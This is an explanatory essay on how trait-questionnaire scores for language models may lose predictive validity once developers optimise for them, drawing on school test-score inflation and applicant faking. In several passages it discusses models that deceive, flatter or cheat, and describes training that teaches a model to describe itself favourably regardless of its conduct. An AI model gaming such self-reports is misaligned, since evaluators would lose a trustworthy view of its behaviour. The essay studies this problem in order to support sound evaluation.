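# How Personality and Trait Scores of Language Models Lose Predictive Validity When Developers Optimize for Them

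## Trait questionnaires for language models and what predictive validity means

A trait instrument is a questionnaire, or a scored set of situations, that psychologists use to measure a lasting tendency in a person, such as agreeableness or honesty. Researchers now give the same instruments to large language models. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research. One reason to test models this way is that the resulting trait scores might help forecast a model's safety-relevant behavior, including whether it deceives or flatters users, cheats on tasks, or breaks rules when it works as an agent with tools.

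If trait scores do predict how a model behaves, developers have a reason to train for good ones. Social scientists have long warned that a measure tends to become distorted once people have a stake in raising it, a pattern known as Campbell's law. Whether this happens to trait scores depends on how the questionnaires work, how a model comes to answer them, and what it means for a score to be predictive.

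### Items, keys and traits

Most trait questionnaires consist of short statements, called items, and a scale on which respondents mark how well each item describes them. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) offers a public-domain questionnaire of 50 items, each with five possible answers from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate". Two of its agreeableness items are "Sympathize with others' feelings" and "Insult people". "Very Accurate" earns 5 points on the first and 1 on the second, and "Very Inaccurate" earns the reverse. A trait's score is the sum of the points on its ten items, so it ranges from 10 to 50.

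"Insult people" is a reverse-keyed item, which means that agreeing with it lowers the agreeableness score. Such items help to separate the trait from response bias, which is the habit of answering toward one end of the scale, or choosing one labeled option, regardless of what the item says. Six of the ten agreeableness items are positively keyed and four are reverse-keyed, so a respondent who answers "Very Accurate" to every item gets 34 points instead of 50. On the extraversion scale, which has five of each, the same answers give 30, the exact midpoint. IPIP questionnaires also mix items from different scales so that respondents have to read each one. If many people gave the same answer throughout, their scores would bunch together, and the correlations between those scores and anything else would be too low.

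The 50 items cover the Big Five, the most widely used set of personality traits in research on language models. *The Role of Peace Attitudes on Sustainable Behaviors*, a study that used a longer Italian questionnaire, defines the five traits roughly as follows. Openness to experience is a need for variety, novelty and change. Conscientiousness is a strong sense of purpose with high aspirations, although IPIP's items for it are more everyday ("Am always prepared"). Extraversion is a preference for company and social stimulation. Agreeableness is a willingness to defer to others in a conflict, although IPIP's version emphasizes sympathy more. Neuroticism is a proneness to sadness, hopelessness and guilt, and IPIP scores it in reverse, as emotional stability.

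A second set of traits, the Dark Triad, is of obvious interest to anyone worried about safety. Paulhus and Williams proposed it in 2002, according to *Short Dark Tetrad*, a Polish adaptation of a related questionnaire. Machiavellianism means being cynical and manipulative, and treating people as instruments. Narcissism combines entitlement, grandiosity and a strong desire for admiration. Psychopathy combines impulsive, callous behavior with little fear, empathy or remorse. The Short Dark Triad measures all three with 27 items. *The Moderating Effects of "Dark" Personality Traits and Message Vividness* gives "most people can be manipulated" as a sample item. In people, these traits are associated with dishonesty. Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2024), in *Filling in the missing pieces*, found the link in 1,916 respondents who could gain by lying, and traced nearly all of it to an aversive core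 that the dark traits share.

### How a model answers, and what training does to the answers

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) used these probabilities to administer questionnaires to 18 models. Each prompt contained a few lines of biography (a fondness for mushroom ravioli, a job in an animal shelter), an instruction to respond in keeping with it, one item, and the answer scale. The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers, such as "1" to "5", and took the most likely one as its response. They presented each item separately so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. They repeated this with 1,250 combinations of biography and wording per model to get enough scores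 to calculate correlations.

Other researchers let the model write out its answer and record the number it gives. That number can change from run to run because the model usually samples its words at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the samples vary.

Parts of the human procedure make little sense for a model. Under the IPIP instructions, respondents compare themselves with people they know of the same sex and roughly the same age, and are promised confidentiality. The items are also on a public web page, so a model's training data very likely includes them. Ye and colleagues warn that this exposure, called data contamination, can lead a model to reproduce memorized patterns instead of revealing its traits.

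Training shapes a model's questionnaire answers in several stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of books, articles and websites. This produces a base model, which can continue a text in almost any voice. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on example requests paired with good responses until it behaves like an assistant. Next, in learning from feedback, human raters compare alternative answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In the AI-feedback variant, another model does the rating, often against a written list of principles. Finally, character training aims to give the model chosen traits and values, such as candor or curiosity. In practice these later stages overlap, and any of them can change a trait score. For example, if raters prefer warm replies, training on their ratings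 may raise the model's agreeableness score even if no one considered the questionnaire.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists check two things before they rely on a trait score. The first is reliability, or whether the measurement gives consistent results. They can test the same people twice and correlate the two sets of scores, or check how well the items of a scale agree with one another, usually with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. *Reliability and Validity of the German Version of the Emotional Style Questionnaire* reports a retest correlation of .71 over six weeks and an alpha of .78 for a neuroticism scale with only two items.

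The second is validity, and a perfectly reliable score can lack it. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), Serapio-García said that a chatbot can rate itself as very agreeable on any questionnaire and still behave aggressively in real tasks under the same prompts. Criterion validity is the degree to which a score relates to some outcome outside the test, called the criterion. Predictive validity is criterion validity for later outcomes. An employer can check it by correlating applicants' test scores with their later job performance. For a language model, the criterion that matters is conduct, which researchers have to measure independently of the questionnaire.

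Serapio-García and colleagues tested criterion validity against 11 other questionnaires, although they also examined social media posts that the models wrote. Agreement between questionnaires is a much weaker result than prediction of behavior. Funder (2009) notes in *Persons, behaviors and situations* that, in human research, questionnaires often correlate far more highly with each other than with anything people do.

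The usual measure of prediction is the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to +1, where 0 means no linear relation. In an invented example, an evaluator gives five models a ten-item honesty questionnaire and then counts how often each deceives a user in staged conversations.

| Model | Honesty score | Deceptive answers (%) | Score minus mean (40) | Rate minus mean (20) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
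| A | 34 | 23 | −6 | +3 | −18 |
| B | 38 | 29 | −2 | +9 | −18 |
| C | 40 | 11 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| D | 42 | 20 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 46 | 17 | +6 | −3 | −18 |

To get r, the evaluator adds up the products (−54) and divides by the square root of the two sums of squared deviations multiplied together. The squared score deviations add up to 80 and the squared rate deviations to 180, so

r = −54 / √(80 × 180) = −54 / 120 = −.45.

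The negative correlation is good news because it means that models with higher honesty scores tend to deceive less. But the relationship is loose. Model E has the highest honesty score, yet it deceives more often than Model C, which scored in the middle. Five models is also a very small sample, and removing Model C alone would change r to −.68.

### Comparing models and changing a model

The table shows only whether the score ranks different models correctly. This is between-model prediction, which a customer or regulator needs when choosing among finished products. Within-model prediction concerns whether changes in one model's score go along with changes in its conduct. A score can have one kind of predictive validity without the other.

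Human psychology has the same distinction. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter, points out that almost everyone talks more at a party than in line at the Department of Motor Vehicles, but the person who talks most at the party probably also talks most in the line. Differences between people can be stable even when each person's behavior changes with the setting. Funder illustrates the other kind of variation with a woman who is dominant at work but not at home. A single overall dominance score would miss this pattern.

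Studies of language models sometimes mix differences between models with variation within a single model. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, but their main correlations are within-model. They ran each model under about 54 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), and measured whether its self-reports and behavior varied together. Serapio-García and colleagues similarly used 1,250 prompt variants. Neither design shows whether ranking models by score would help a customer choose the better-behaved one.

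The distinction matters most once training is involved. Suppose the developer of Model A trains it until its honesty score rises from 34 to 46. The best-fitting line through the table has a slope of −54/80, or about −0.68 percentage points of deception per point of score, which implies that the deception rate would fall by about 8 points, from 23 percent to 15. That forecast holds only if the training changed the model's disposition (its tendency to behave a certain way across situations and ways of asking) as well as its answers to ten items. The table can't establish that, because it only compares five models as they happened to be.

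### What counts as good prediction in people

Broad traits predict single behaviors weakly even in humans. Kocielnik and colleagues put the usual ceiling at about r = .20. Walter Mischel, whose 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* set off a long dispute over whether traits matter, gave a range of .20 to .30, and Funder notes that the upper limit later rose to .40. Experiments with real choices fit the lower figures. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) pooled 770 studies of economic games, in which players decide how much to share or cooperate, and found average correlations between −.18 and .26 across 51 traits.

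Small correlations are still useful. If a prediction would be right half the time by chance, a common rule of thumb adds half of r to that 50 percent, which gives 60 percent accuracy at r = .20 and 70 percent at r = .40.

Questionnaires predict behavior better when their questions are more specific to it. Those based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, a model from social psychology, measure what people intend to do in one situation. A Big Five item has respondents say whether they are cautious in general, while an intention item has them say whether they intend to flip cards carefully in a particular card game. *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (Armitage and Conner, 2001) found an average correlation of .47 between intention and behavior over 48 tests. Much of that behavior was self-reported. Intention and people's sense of control over the act together correlated .55 with self-reported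 behavior and .44 with observed behavior.

Honesty gives a closer parallel to the safety case. *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) reanalyzed 16 studies in which most participants rolled a die or tossed a coin in private and won money by reporting the right result. The experimenters could not tell who had lied, but they could estimate the share of liars from how far the reported wins exceeded chance. Of the Big Five traits, only agreeableness clearly predicted lying, and its effect was weak. Honesty-Humility, a trait from a rival six-factor model, predicted lying much better. The estimated chance of lying was 38.1 percent for people one standard deviation below the average on this trait and 14.8 percent for people one above. Some of its items come close to asking about cheating outright, which helps explain the advantage. Funder sees a drawback in measuring a trait this narrowly,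 because a score that only restates the behavior it predicts explains very little.

The invented −.45 would be an excellent result for a broad trait compared with these figures. So far, broad trait scores have predicted little of what language models do, although models might seem easier to predict than people. An evaluator can run one model through hundreds of situations and average the results, and average behavior is more predictable than any single act.

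### Why developers want a cheap predictor

A model can complete a 50-item questionnaire with 50 short answers. Measuring its conduct directly takes much more work. An evaluator has to build realistic scenarios, run the model through them, often with tools and many steps, and have someone grade the transcripts. Rare misconduct also requires a large sample. If a model deceives users in one conversation out of 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it even once. If a questionnaire score could replace this work, developers could check every new version during training, and outside evaluators could compare models without a laboratory. Kocielnik and colleagues write that self-reports are attractive because they take fewer resources than behavioral tests, provided we know when the self-reports can be trusted.

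Trait questionnaires are easy to administer, which also makes their scores convenient to optimize. A developer can train a model toward a better score, or produce several candidate versions and release the one that scores best. Evaluators then need to know how much a good score revealed about a model's safety-relevant conduct before this optimization, and how much it still reveals afterward.

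## What happened when school test scores became targets

American schools have decades of experience with pressure to raise test scores. In 1951 E. F. Lindquist, an important early figure in standardized achievement testing, warned that wide use of a test would tend to "reduce the correlation between the test series and the criterion series." Daniel Koretz, a Harvard testing researcher, quotes the warning in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (2015). By "criterion series" Lindquist meant the achievement that people want to draw conclusions about. He expected teachers to treat the tested behavior as the goal of instruction and neglect what the schooling was for. The test would then lose predictive validity, as a trait score might when developers train a language model to score well on it.

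### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programs, stated the warning in general form in 1976. The more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, the more it is subject to "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to track.

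One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Some departments under pressure to raise it failed to record complaints, which made the rate inaccurate. Plea bargaining did more harm because it raised the rate while making the justice system worse. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some that he had not committed.

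Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable under "normal teaching aimed at general competence," but that once scores become the goal of teaching, they "lose their value as indicators of educational status" and distort education. In Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on how much each pupil's test score rose taught the answers to questions on the final test. They defended this by pointing out that the agreed goal was to improve scores on that one test. Campbell took such cases seriously but acknowledged that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

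The economist Charles Goodhart had made a similar point about British monetary policy in 1975. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law has several formal variants, which differ in how the relationship between the measure and what it is meant to measure breaks down.

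Goodhart's law concerns only the link between a measure and what it measures. Campbell also predicted that targeting a measure would damage what it measures. If a developer trains a model toward a high honesty score, then under Goodhart's law the score stops being informative, but the model need not get worse. If Campbell is also right, the training might make the model less honest, for example by rewarding it for describing itself favorably whether or not the description is true.

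### How preparation can reach the test and miss the subject

A test covers a small sample of what its users care about. *Why We Should Care About Test Score Inflation*, by the education blogger Eduwonkette (2008), repeats Koretz's example of a vocabulary test that uses about 40 words to represent 11,000. A student who memorized just those 40 would get a perfect score after learning less than half a percent of the 11,000. This is score inflation, in which a score rises more than the thing it is meant to measure.

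Memorizing the sample is an extreme case, and teachers respond to tests in many other ways. *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) proposed a classification of these responses that Koretz still used in 2015. Teachers may spend more time on instruction, work harder or find better methods, all of which are likely to produce real learning. At the other extreme, they may cheat. Reallocation and coaching fall in between.

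Reallocation means moving teaching time toward the material that the test emphasizes. In an invented example, mathematics consists of four equally important topics, and the test covers two of them. A class starts with 50 percent mastery of each topic, and its teacher then shifts time to the tested ones. Mastery rises to 80 percent on the tested topics and falls to 40 percent on the other two. The test score rises from 50 to 80, but overall mastery of mathematics rises only from 50 to 60, so 20 of the 30 points are inflation. Nobody cheated, and the students did learn the tested topics, but it is a mistake to treat those topics as representative of the rest.

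Coaching targets incidental features of the test, such as question format or how graders award points. Koretz gives the example of a test-preparation book that had students memorize common whole-number solutions to the Pythagorean theorem, such as 3, 4 and 5. They could then answer questions about right triangles without understanding the theorem. In such cases, the score is misleading even about a topic the test covers.

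Both kinds of preparation depend on knowing roughly what will be on the test, which is often easy. Over five years, New York's eighth-grade mathematics tests included 12 questions on one standard about applying percentages, and 11 took one of two forms. In seventh grade, four of five questions on scientific notation required students to pick the largest of four numbers written with powers of ten. A student could choose the one with the biggest exponent, and break any tie by looking at the number in front, without learning what an exponent is.

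Test makers have good reasons to ask similar questions each year. These are cheaper to write and make scores easier to compare, and parents and teachers protest when a test surprises them. As Koretz argued in Education Week (2008), even a test perfectly matched to the curriculum will produce inflated scores if people neglect other material that matters.

### Gains on a target test and on an audit test

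To measure inflation, researchers compare gains on the high-stakes test with gains on an audit test, which covers the same subject but gives nobody much reason to prepare for it. If students have learned more mathematics, both scores should rise. The usual audit test in the United States is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that is given to samples of students and produces no scores for individual schools. The comparison is crude because two tests never cover quite the same skills. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, consider it useful only when the gap between the two gains is very large.

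The first empirical study of score inflation took place in a large, poor urban school district that agreed to take part only if it stayed anonymous. The district had used one commercial test, Test C, until 1986 and then switched to another, Test B. In 1990 Koretz, Linn and colleagues gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools selected at random from their sample (*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, 1991). They reported results in grade equivalents, where each tenth of a point is one month of schooling and the average for third-graders tested in spring was about 3.7.

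The median school scored 4.25 in mathematics in 1986, the last year of Test C. The median fell to 3.7 when the district switched to Test B, then rose to 4.3 by 1990. On Test C, readministered that year, the median school scored only 3.83, about four months lower than in 1986. After the researchers adjusted for the tests' different national norms, the gap between Test B and Test C was about six months. Other students took a test with the same content as Test B but different kinds of questions, including open-ended ones. They scored seven months lower on it than on Test B, even after the researchers allowed for its greater difficulty.

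The reading results were less clear. Reading scores on Test C had also dropped about four months since 1986, but students who took both tests in 1990 had the same median grade equivalent on each. Reading scores on Test B had hardly risen since its introduction, so there was less gain that could have been inflated.

The tests were better matched in Kentucky. In the early 1990s, the state began to reward and penalize schools according to their results on a new set of tests, called KIRIS, which the legislature required to reflect NAEP's content frameworks. After two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS, Koretz reports, but not at all on NAEP. Koretz and Sheila Barron found in 1998 that mathematics gains over three years were about four times as large on KIRIS as on NAEP. KIRIS relied mainly on written answers and practical tasks,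 so score inflation isn't limited to multiple-choice tests. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996), Koretz, Barron and colleagues found that teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

In Texas, students had to pass the state test, the TAAS, to graduate from high school, and scores affected how the state judged teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared fourth-grade reading gains from 1994 to 1998 on the TAAS and on NAEP, a national test. Scores rose by .31 to .49 of a standard deviation on the TAAS, but on NAEP they rose by .13 for white students and .15 for students of color, close to the national trend. Some of the improvement in Texas was real, since fourth-grade mathematics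 scores on NAEP rose by .25 to .43 of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1996, well ahead of the country as a whole. The mathematics gains on the TAAS were still larger than those on NAEP.

Klein and colleagues also looked at whether the TAAS still ranked students and schools correctly. A few weeks after the state test, they gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. The table shows some of the correlations between test scores, first for individual students and then for school averages.

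| Pair of tests | r across students | r across schools |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended math and hands-on science | .53 | .71 |
| TAAS math and open-ended math | .46 | .02 |
| TAAS math and hands-on science | .48 | .03 |
| TAAS math and TAAS reading | .81 | .85 |

Correlations normally rise when researchers average scores by school, because errors in individual scores cancel out, and this happened with the outside tests. But schools' average TAAS scores were almost uncorrelated with their averages on the other tests (.02), even though individual TAAS scores remained moderately predictive. With only 20 schools, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −.43 to .46, but even the top of that range is well below .71. Schools may have differed in how intensively they prepared for the TAAS, which would have hidden differences in achievement. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to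 draw conclusions from these schools, which all came from one part of the state and were not chosen to represent it.

### Phelps's objection: lax security

Richard Phelps, a longtime critic of this research, thinks it gets the cause of rising scores wrong. His paper *The Source of Lake Wobegon* revisits reports by John Cannell, a West Virginia physician who discovered in 1987 that every state was scoring above the national average on elementary achievement tests. Districts bought these tests from publishers and administered them without outside supervision. Staff could read the questions in advance, allow extra time, reuse the same form for years and do the scoring themselves. With one exception, the tests carried no legal consequences for anyone. Phelps concludes that scores rose because security was lax, regardless of the stakes.

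Phelps supports this with a rough index of inflation, which measures how far each state's scores were above the national median after adjusting for its NAEP results. States with lax security averaged 10.6 percentage points and those with tight security 8.9. But on the same index, states with high-stakes tests averaged 11.4 points and those without averaged 8.2. That difference is larger and points toward the explanation Phelps rejects, although it was not statistically significant. The security comparison also rests on only 12 lax states and six tight ones, so the index can't settle which explanation is right.

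Phelps and Koretz disagree partly about what counts as high stakes. Phelps reserves the term for consequences written into law or regulations, such as a withheld diploma. Koretz applies it wherever educators feel strong pressure to raise scores, as they did in the anonymous district. Under Koretz's definition, the two explanations are compatible, because a superintendent who wants a good headline has a motive to raise scores, and poor security is one means of doing it.

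The district study also included a check for cheating. A few weeks after the official Test B, about 135 students took a parallel form with the same design but different questions. If their teachers had leaked the official questions or given them extra time, their scores should have fallen on the new form. Scores on the two forms differed by no more than one month of schooling, though Koretz and colleagues point out that practice from the first sitting may have hidden a drop. The result still suggests that students had learned to do well on tests like Test B, and that this skill did not carry over to other mathematics tests.

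Phelps's other main argument is that coaching barely works. A 1990 review of 21 studies found that preparation courses raised scores on the SAT, the college admissions test, by only .09 of a standard deviation in the verbal section and .16 in mathematics. These results are a good reason to doubt test-preparation companies' advertising, but they are weaker evidence about schools, where teachers can spend years shifting instruction toward tested material.

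Cheating probably accounts for some inflation. Texas teachers gave the TAAS to their own students, and Klein and colleagues mention documented cases of cheating in the state. But Texas replaced its questions every year, and TAAS gains were still far larger than NAEP gains. Even *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, a hostile article in Nonpartisan Education Review, which also published Phelps's analysis, accepts that score inflation is real and common. The remaining dispute is over how much comes from cheating and how much from teaching.

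### When preparing for the test teaches the skill

Researchers in language testing use the term "washback" for a test's effect on the teaching that precedes it, and they do not assume that this effect is harmful. Students will drill grammar if an English exam consists of grammar questions, but if it requires them to hold a conversation, they will practice conversation, which is what most of them wanted to learn. Charles Alderson and Dianne Wall argued in 1993 that both those who thought washback was harmful and those who thought it was beneficial had asserted such effects more often than they had observed them. Samuel Messick added in 1996 that washback is most likely to be good when students prepare for the test in much the same way as they would learn the language.

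There is some evidence for beneficial washback in schools. Phelps describes studies by the economist John Bishop, who compared places with and without a required graduation exam. Bishop looked at scores on no-stakes tests that students took years before the exam. Students in places with the exam scored higher after he controlled for other factors. On an international test, the advantage was larger among 13-year-olds than among nine-year-olds, who were further from the exam. Score inflation is an unlikely explanation because nobody had much reason to prepare for the no-stakes tests. But places that adopt graduation exams may differ from others in ways that Bishop could not measure.

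A test has good washback only if it is hard to prepare for without learning the subject. The economist Eric Hanushek suggested in 2009 that schools draw each student's questions at random from a very large bank that covers all the relevant material. They could publish the bank in advance, because studying all of it would mean studying the subject. Koretz thinks such a scheme would first require agreement on what the subject includes. The questions would also have to vary in both content and incidental features, or students could still learn tricks.

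### What carries over to language models

Trait questionnaires are even more predictable than school tests. New York wrote new questions each year, while the 50 IPIP items stay the same. A model can learn which answers earn points, just as a student learns to look for the largest exponent. If the items appear in the model's training data (data contamination), the effect is the same as leaking a test, even if no one at the developer intended it.

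Questionnaire scores are also easier to inflate than school test scores. A student has to do some mathematics to answer a mathematics question, so even a badly inflated score reflects some ability. A model's questionnaire answers only describe its conduct, and Serapio-García pointed out that the description need not match the conduct. Trait tests that put a model in a situation and score what it does are closer to school tests in this respect.

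In Texas, each school chose how to prepare its students, and the correlation with other tests vanished when school averages were compared. Developers similarly decide how to train their own models. If some train hard toward trait scores and others don't, the scores could become uninformative for comparing models from different developers, even if they still distinguished between models that one developer had trained in the same way.

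The analogy is weakest on how much control each side has over the scores. Teachers influence scores indirectly, through limited hours with students who forget things and get bored. A developer can directly adjust a model's parameters to make the desired answers more likely, and can repeat this many thousands of times. A gap that took two or three years to appear in Kentucky could appear within a single training run.

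The same power could produce much better washback than any school can. A teacher who spends an extra hour on tested topics has one less hour for everything else, but a developer has more room to widen the training. The developer can write or generate a huge variety of situations in which a model might deceive, flatter or cheat, much like Hanushek's question bank. If the situations were varied enough, the developer might have to train the disposition itself to get a good score.

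But someone would have to decide what belongs in the bank, which is the problem Koretz raised. Mathematics teachers can start from a curriculum, but no one has a complete list of the situations a deployed model will meet, and serious misconduct may depend on circumstances that never came up in training. The developer also often writes both the training material and the test. If it draws both from the same list, a model could get a perfect score and still behave badly in every kind of situation the list left out.

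## Faking on personality tests in hiring

A job applicant who never prepares can still agree with the questionnaire item "Am always prepared." Employers who use personality questionnaires therefore face a problem very similar to inflated trait scores in language models. Applicants describe their own conduct, can usually tell which answers look best, and have a job at stake.

Psychologists call it faking when applicants shape their answers to get an offer. *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests* (Tett and Simonet, 2021) includes outright lying, embellishing the truth, and picking whatever answer the employer seems to want without considering whether it is true. Self-deception is different because people who deceive themselves believe the flattering description.

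### How far scores rise

Researchers have measured faking mainly in two ways. In directed-faking experiments, they tell people to answer as an ideal candidate would and compare the results with honest answers. In field comparisons, they compare the scores of real applicants with those of non-applicants. Viswesvaran and Ones (1999) pooled the experiments, and *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) pooled the field comparisons. The table shows the average difference on each trait, in standard deviations, as reported in *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests* (Huber, Kuncel and colleagues, 2021). The experimental figures come from studies in which the same people answered both ways.

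| Trait | Told to fake, compared with honest answers | Real applicants, compared with non-applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | .93 | .50 |
| Conscientiousness | .89 | .52 |
| Openness | .76 | .15 |
| Extraversion | .54 | .13 |
| Agreeableness | .47 | .19 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of .89 standard deviations puts the average faked conscientiousness score above about 81 percent of honest ones. The average real applicant scores above about 70 percent of non-applicants. So applicants seem to fake less than they could, and they concentrate their faking on emotional stability and conscientiousness, which matter in almost every job. Birkeland and colleagues also found larger differences between applicants and non-applicants on questionnaires that measure the Big Five directly than on indirect measures.

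Huber and colleagues point out that in field comparisons, applicants and non-applicants may differ for reasons other than faking, since employers have already selected their staff and some people have quit. Testing the same people twice avoids this problem. For *Do applicants fake?*, researchers asked people who had applied for a job to retake the same questionnaire honestly. Between 30 and 50 percent had raised their scores when applying, depending on how large a difference the researchers required to count a score as raised. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, a meta-analysis of 20 studies with this design, confirms that people describe themselves more favorably as applicants, although the order of the two sittings affects the size of the difference.

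If 30 to 50 percent of applicants measurably raise their scores, at least half do not. Mueller-Hanson (2002) concluded in a dissertation that some people fake substantially and others hardly at all, depending on their attitudes and personality. This unevenness affects prediction more than the average rise in scores does.

### Why an uneven rise changes who gets the job

In an invented example, six people apply for two jobs, and the employer hires the two with the highest conscientiousness scores. The table also shows the performance rating each applicant would later earn.

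| Applicant | Job rating | Honest score | Score if everyone adds 5 | Score if only E exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 42 | 47 | 42 |
| B | 8 | 40 | 45 | 40 |
| C | 5 | 38 | 43 | 38 |
| D | 7 | 34 | 39 | 34 |
| E | 4 | 32 | 37 | 44 |
| F | 5 | 30 | 35 | 30 |

If everyone answers honestly, the employer hires A and B, whose ratings average 7.5, and the correlation between score and rating is .65. If everyone adds five points, every score is wrong, but the ranking, the correlation and the two hires stay the same. If only E exaggerates, the employer hires E and A and misses B, who would have been the best worker. The average rating of the two hires falls to 5.5, and the correlation falls to zero.

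Psychologists disagree about whether faking raises all applicants' scores by the same amount. In *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts* (Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, 2007), five former editors of the two main journals on personnel selection discuss the question. One of them, John Hollenbeck, argued that for most applicants faking raises scores by a constant amount. Robert Tett and Neil Christiansen replied that the amount can't be constant, because people who are low on a trait have more room to exaggerate.

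The editors partly accepted this in their rejoinder, *Are We Getting Fooled Again?* (Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, 2007). They pointed out that nobody can outscore a perfectly conscientious person who gives the best answer to all 20 items of a scale, and they expected the people at the bottom to stay there. But fakers can tie with that person and outscore everyone whose honest score is good but not perfect. Michael Campion, one of the editors, had seen this with a client, where 5 percent of applicants got perfect scores. He thought it very unlikely that anyone was so virtuous, and because the client hired very selectively, these applicants were displacing an equal number of more honest ones.

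### Whether scores still predict job performance

Several well-known studies found that faking did little harm to predictive validity. Hough and colleagues (1990) compared validity between respondents who seemed accurate and those whose answers looked too desirable. According to Morgeson and colleagues, fewer than a third of the comparisons showed a significant difference. *Effects of Impression Management and Self-Deception on the Predictive Validity of Personality Constructs* (Barrick and Mount, 1996) found that applicants in two samples distorted their answers. Their conscientiousness scores still predicted supervisors' ratings, with estimated correlations of .41 and .39, and the distortion did not weaken these correlations. *Role of Social Desirability in Personality Testing for Personnel Selection* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss, 1996) found that statistically removing the tendency to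 give desirable answers left validity unchanged.

Campion's review of the wider literature was less reassuring, with eight of 18 studies finding that faking affected validity and ten finding that it did not. Hollenbeck suspected that none of the eight had shown a statistically significant difference between two correlations. Comparisons of applicants with current employees, who have less reason to fake, are also mixed. Morgeson and colleagues cite one meta-analysis in which validity was higher for applicants (.20 against .15) and another in which it was lower (.06 against .09).

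However, a correlation across all applicants is a poor way to detect the harm that Campion described. Suppose that 100 people apply for ten jobs, and that honest scores would correlate .15 with later performance. Five applicants, who are average workers as a group, fake scores 2.5 standard deviations above the honest mean. The expected correlation falls only from .15 to about .13, and a researcher would need roughly 30,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. But the five fakers take about half of the jobs. If everyone answered honestly, the ten people hired would perform .26 of a standard deviation better, on average, than applicants chosen at random. Faking cuts that advantage to about .15, so the employer loses about two-fifths of the benefit of testing.

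The damage is concentrated among the top scorers, who are the people an employer hires. Morgeson and colleagues cite two studies in which faking did not affect validity but still changed who would be hired, especially when employers hired fewer people and worked down from the highest score. Griffith and colleagues retested applicants six months after they were hired, and some who had scored high on conscientiousness now scored lower. Tett and Simonet report that the later scores would have led to substantially different hiring decisions. They add that Mueller-Hanson and colleagues got similar results in 2003 with participants who had an incentive to fake, which produces a more realistic amount of faking than telling people to fake.

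Simulations help explain why studies of overall validity disagree. In *Faking and the Validity of Conscientiousness* (2008), Komar, Brown and colleagues simulated 4,500 faking conditions. They varied, among other things, how many people faked, how much they faked, how much that amount varied, and how faking was related to conscientiousness and to job performance. In an earlier conference version, *The Validity of Conscientiousness in the Presence of Faking* (2007), they reported that all six parameters and their interactions affected both the size and the direction of the change in validity. No single figure for the effect of faking can therefore hold for every employer.

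### When faking raises the correlation

Faking can make a score more predictive. Huber and colleagues analyzed questionnaires from 652 online workers. They told some to fake and gave others a subtle incentive to do so. Their results suggested that faking artificially strengthened the link between ordinary rating-scale scores and the criteria, which included self-reported work behavior and grades. The scores also became worse measures of the traits themselves. Questionnaires in which people must choose between equally attractive statements were harder to fake but did not keep more of their validity. HumRRO, the research organization where Huber works, offers the explanation that faked answers may reflect what people think an ideal employee is like, which could itself be related to performance.

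Applicants' answers seem to reflect an idea of the ideal applicant. Morgeson and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Schmit and Ryan in which the five traits had an average correlation of .01 among students. The factors that emerged among applicants had an average correlation of .34, and the most prominent one combined items from four scales that together described an ideal applicant.

Some psychologists don't see faking as a problem. Kevin Murphy, another of the editors, joked that we already have a word for saying what we ought to say: "civilization." He worried more about applicants who can't work out which answer an employer wants, since they may also misread colleagues and customers. Some evidence supports this view. A 1998 study found that people who faked more also sold more, though a later study of retail sales found no relationship.

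Tett and Simonet object that an employer who wants social skill should measure it directly. If a conscientiousness score reflects social skill instead, the employer still has no measure of conscientiousness. The correlation with performance ratings may also exaggerate how well fakers do their jobs, because someone who can make a good impression on a questionnaire may be equally good at impressing the supervisor who rates their performance. In a study by Peterson and colleagues, people who faked more on a conscientiousness scale also engaged in more counterproductive behavior at work.

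### The Morgeson debate: how much validity there was to lose

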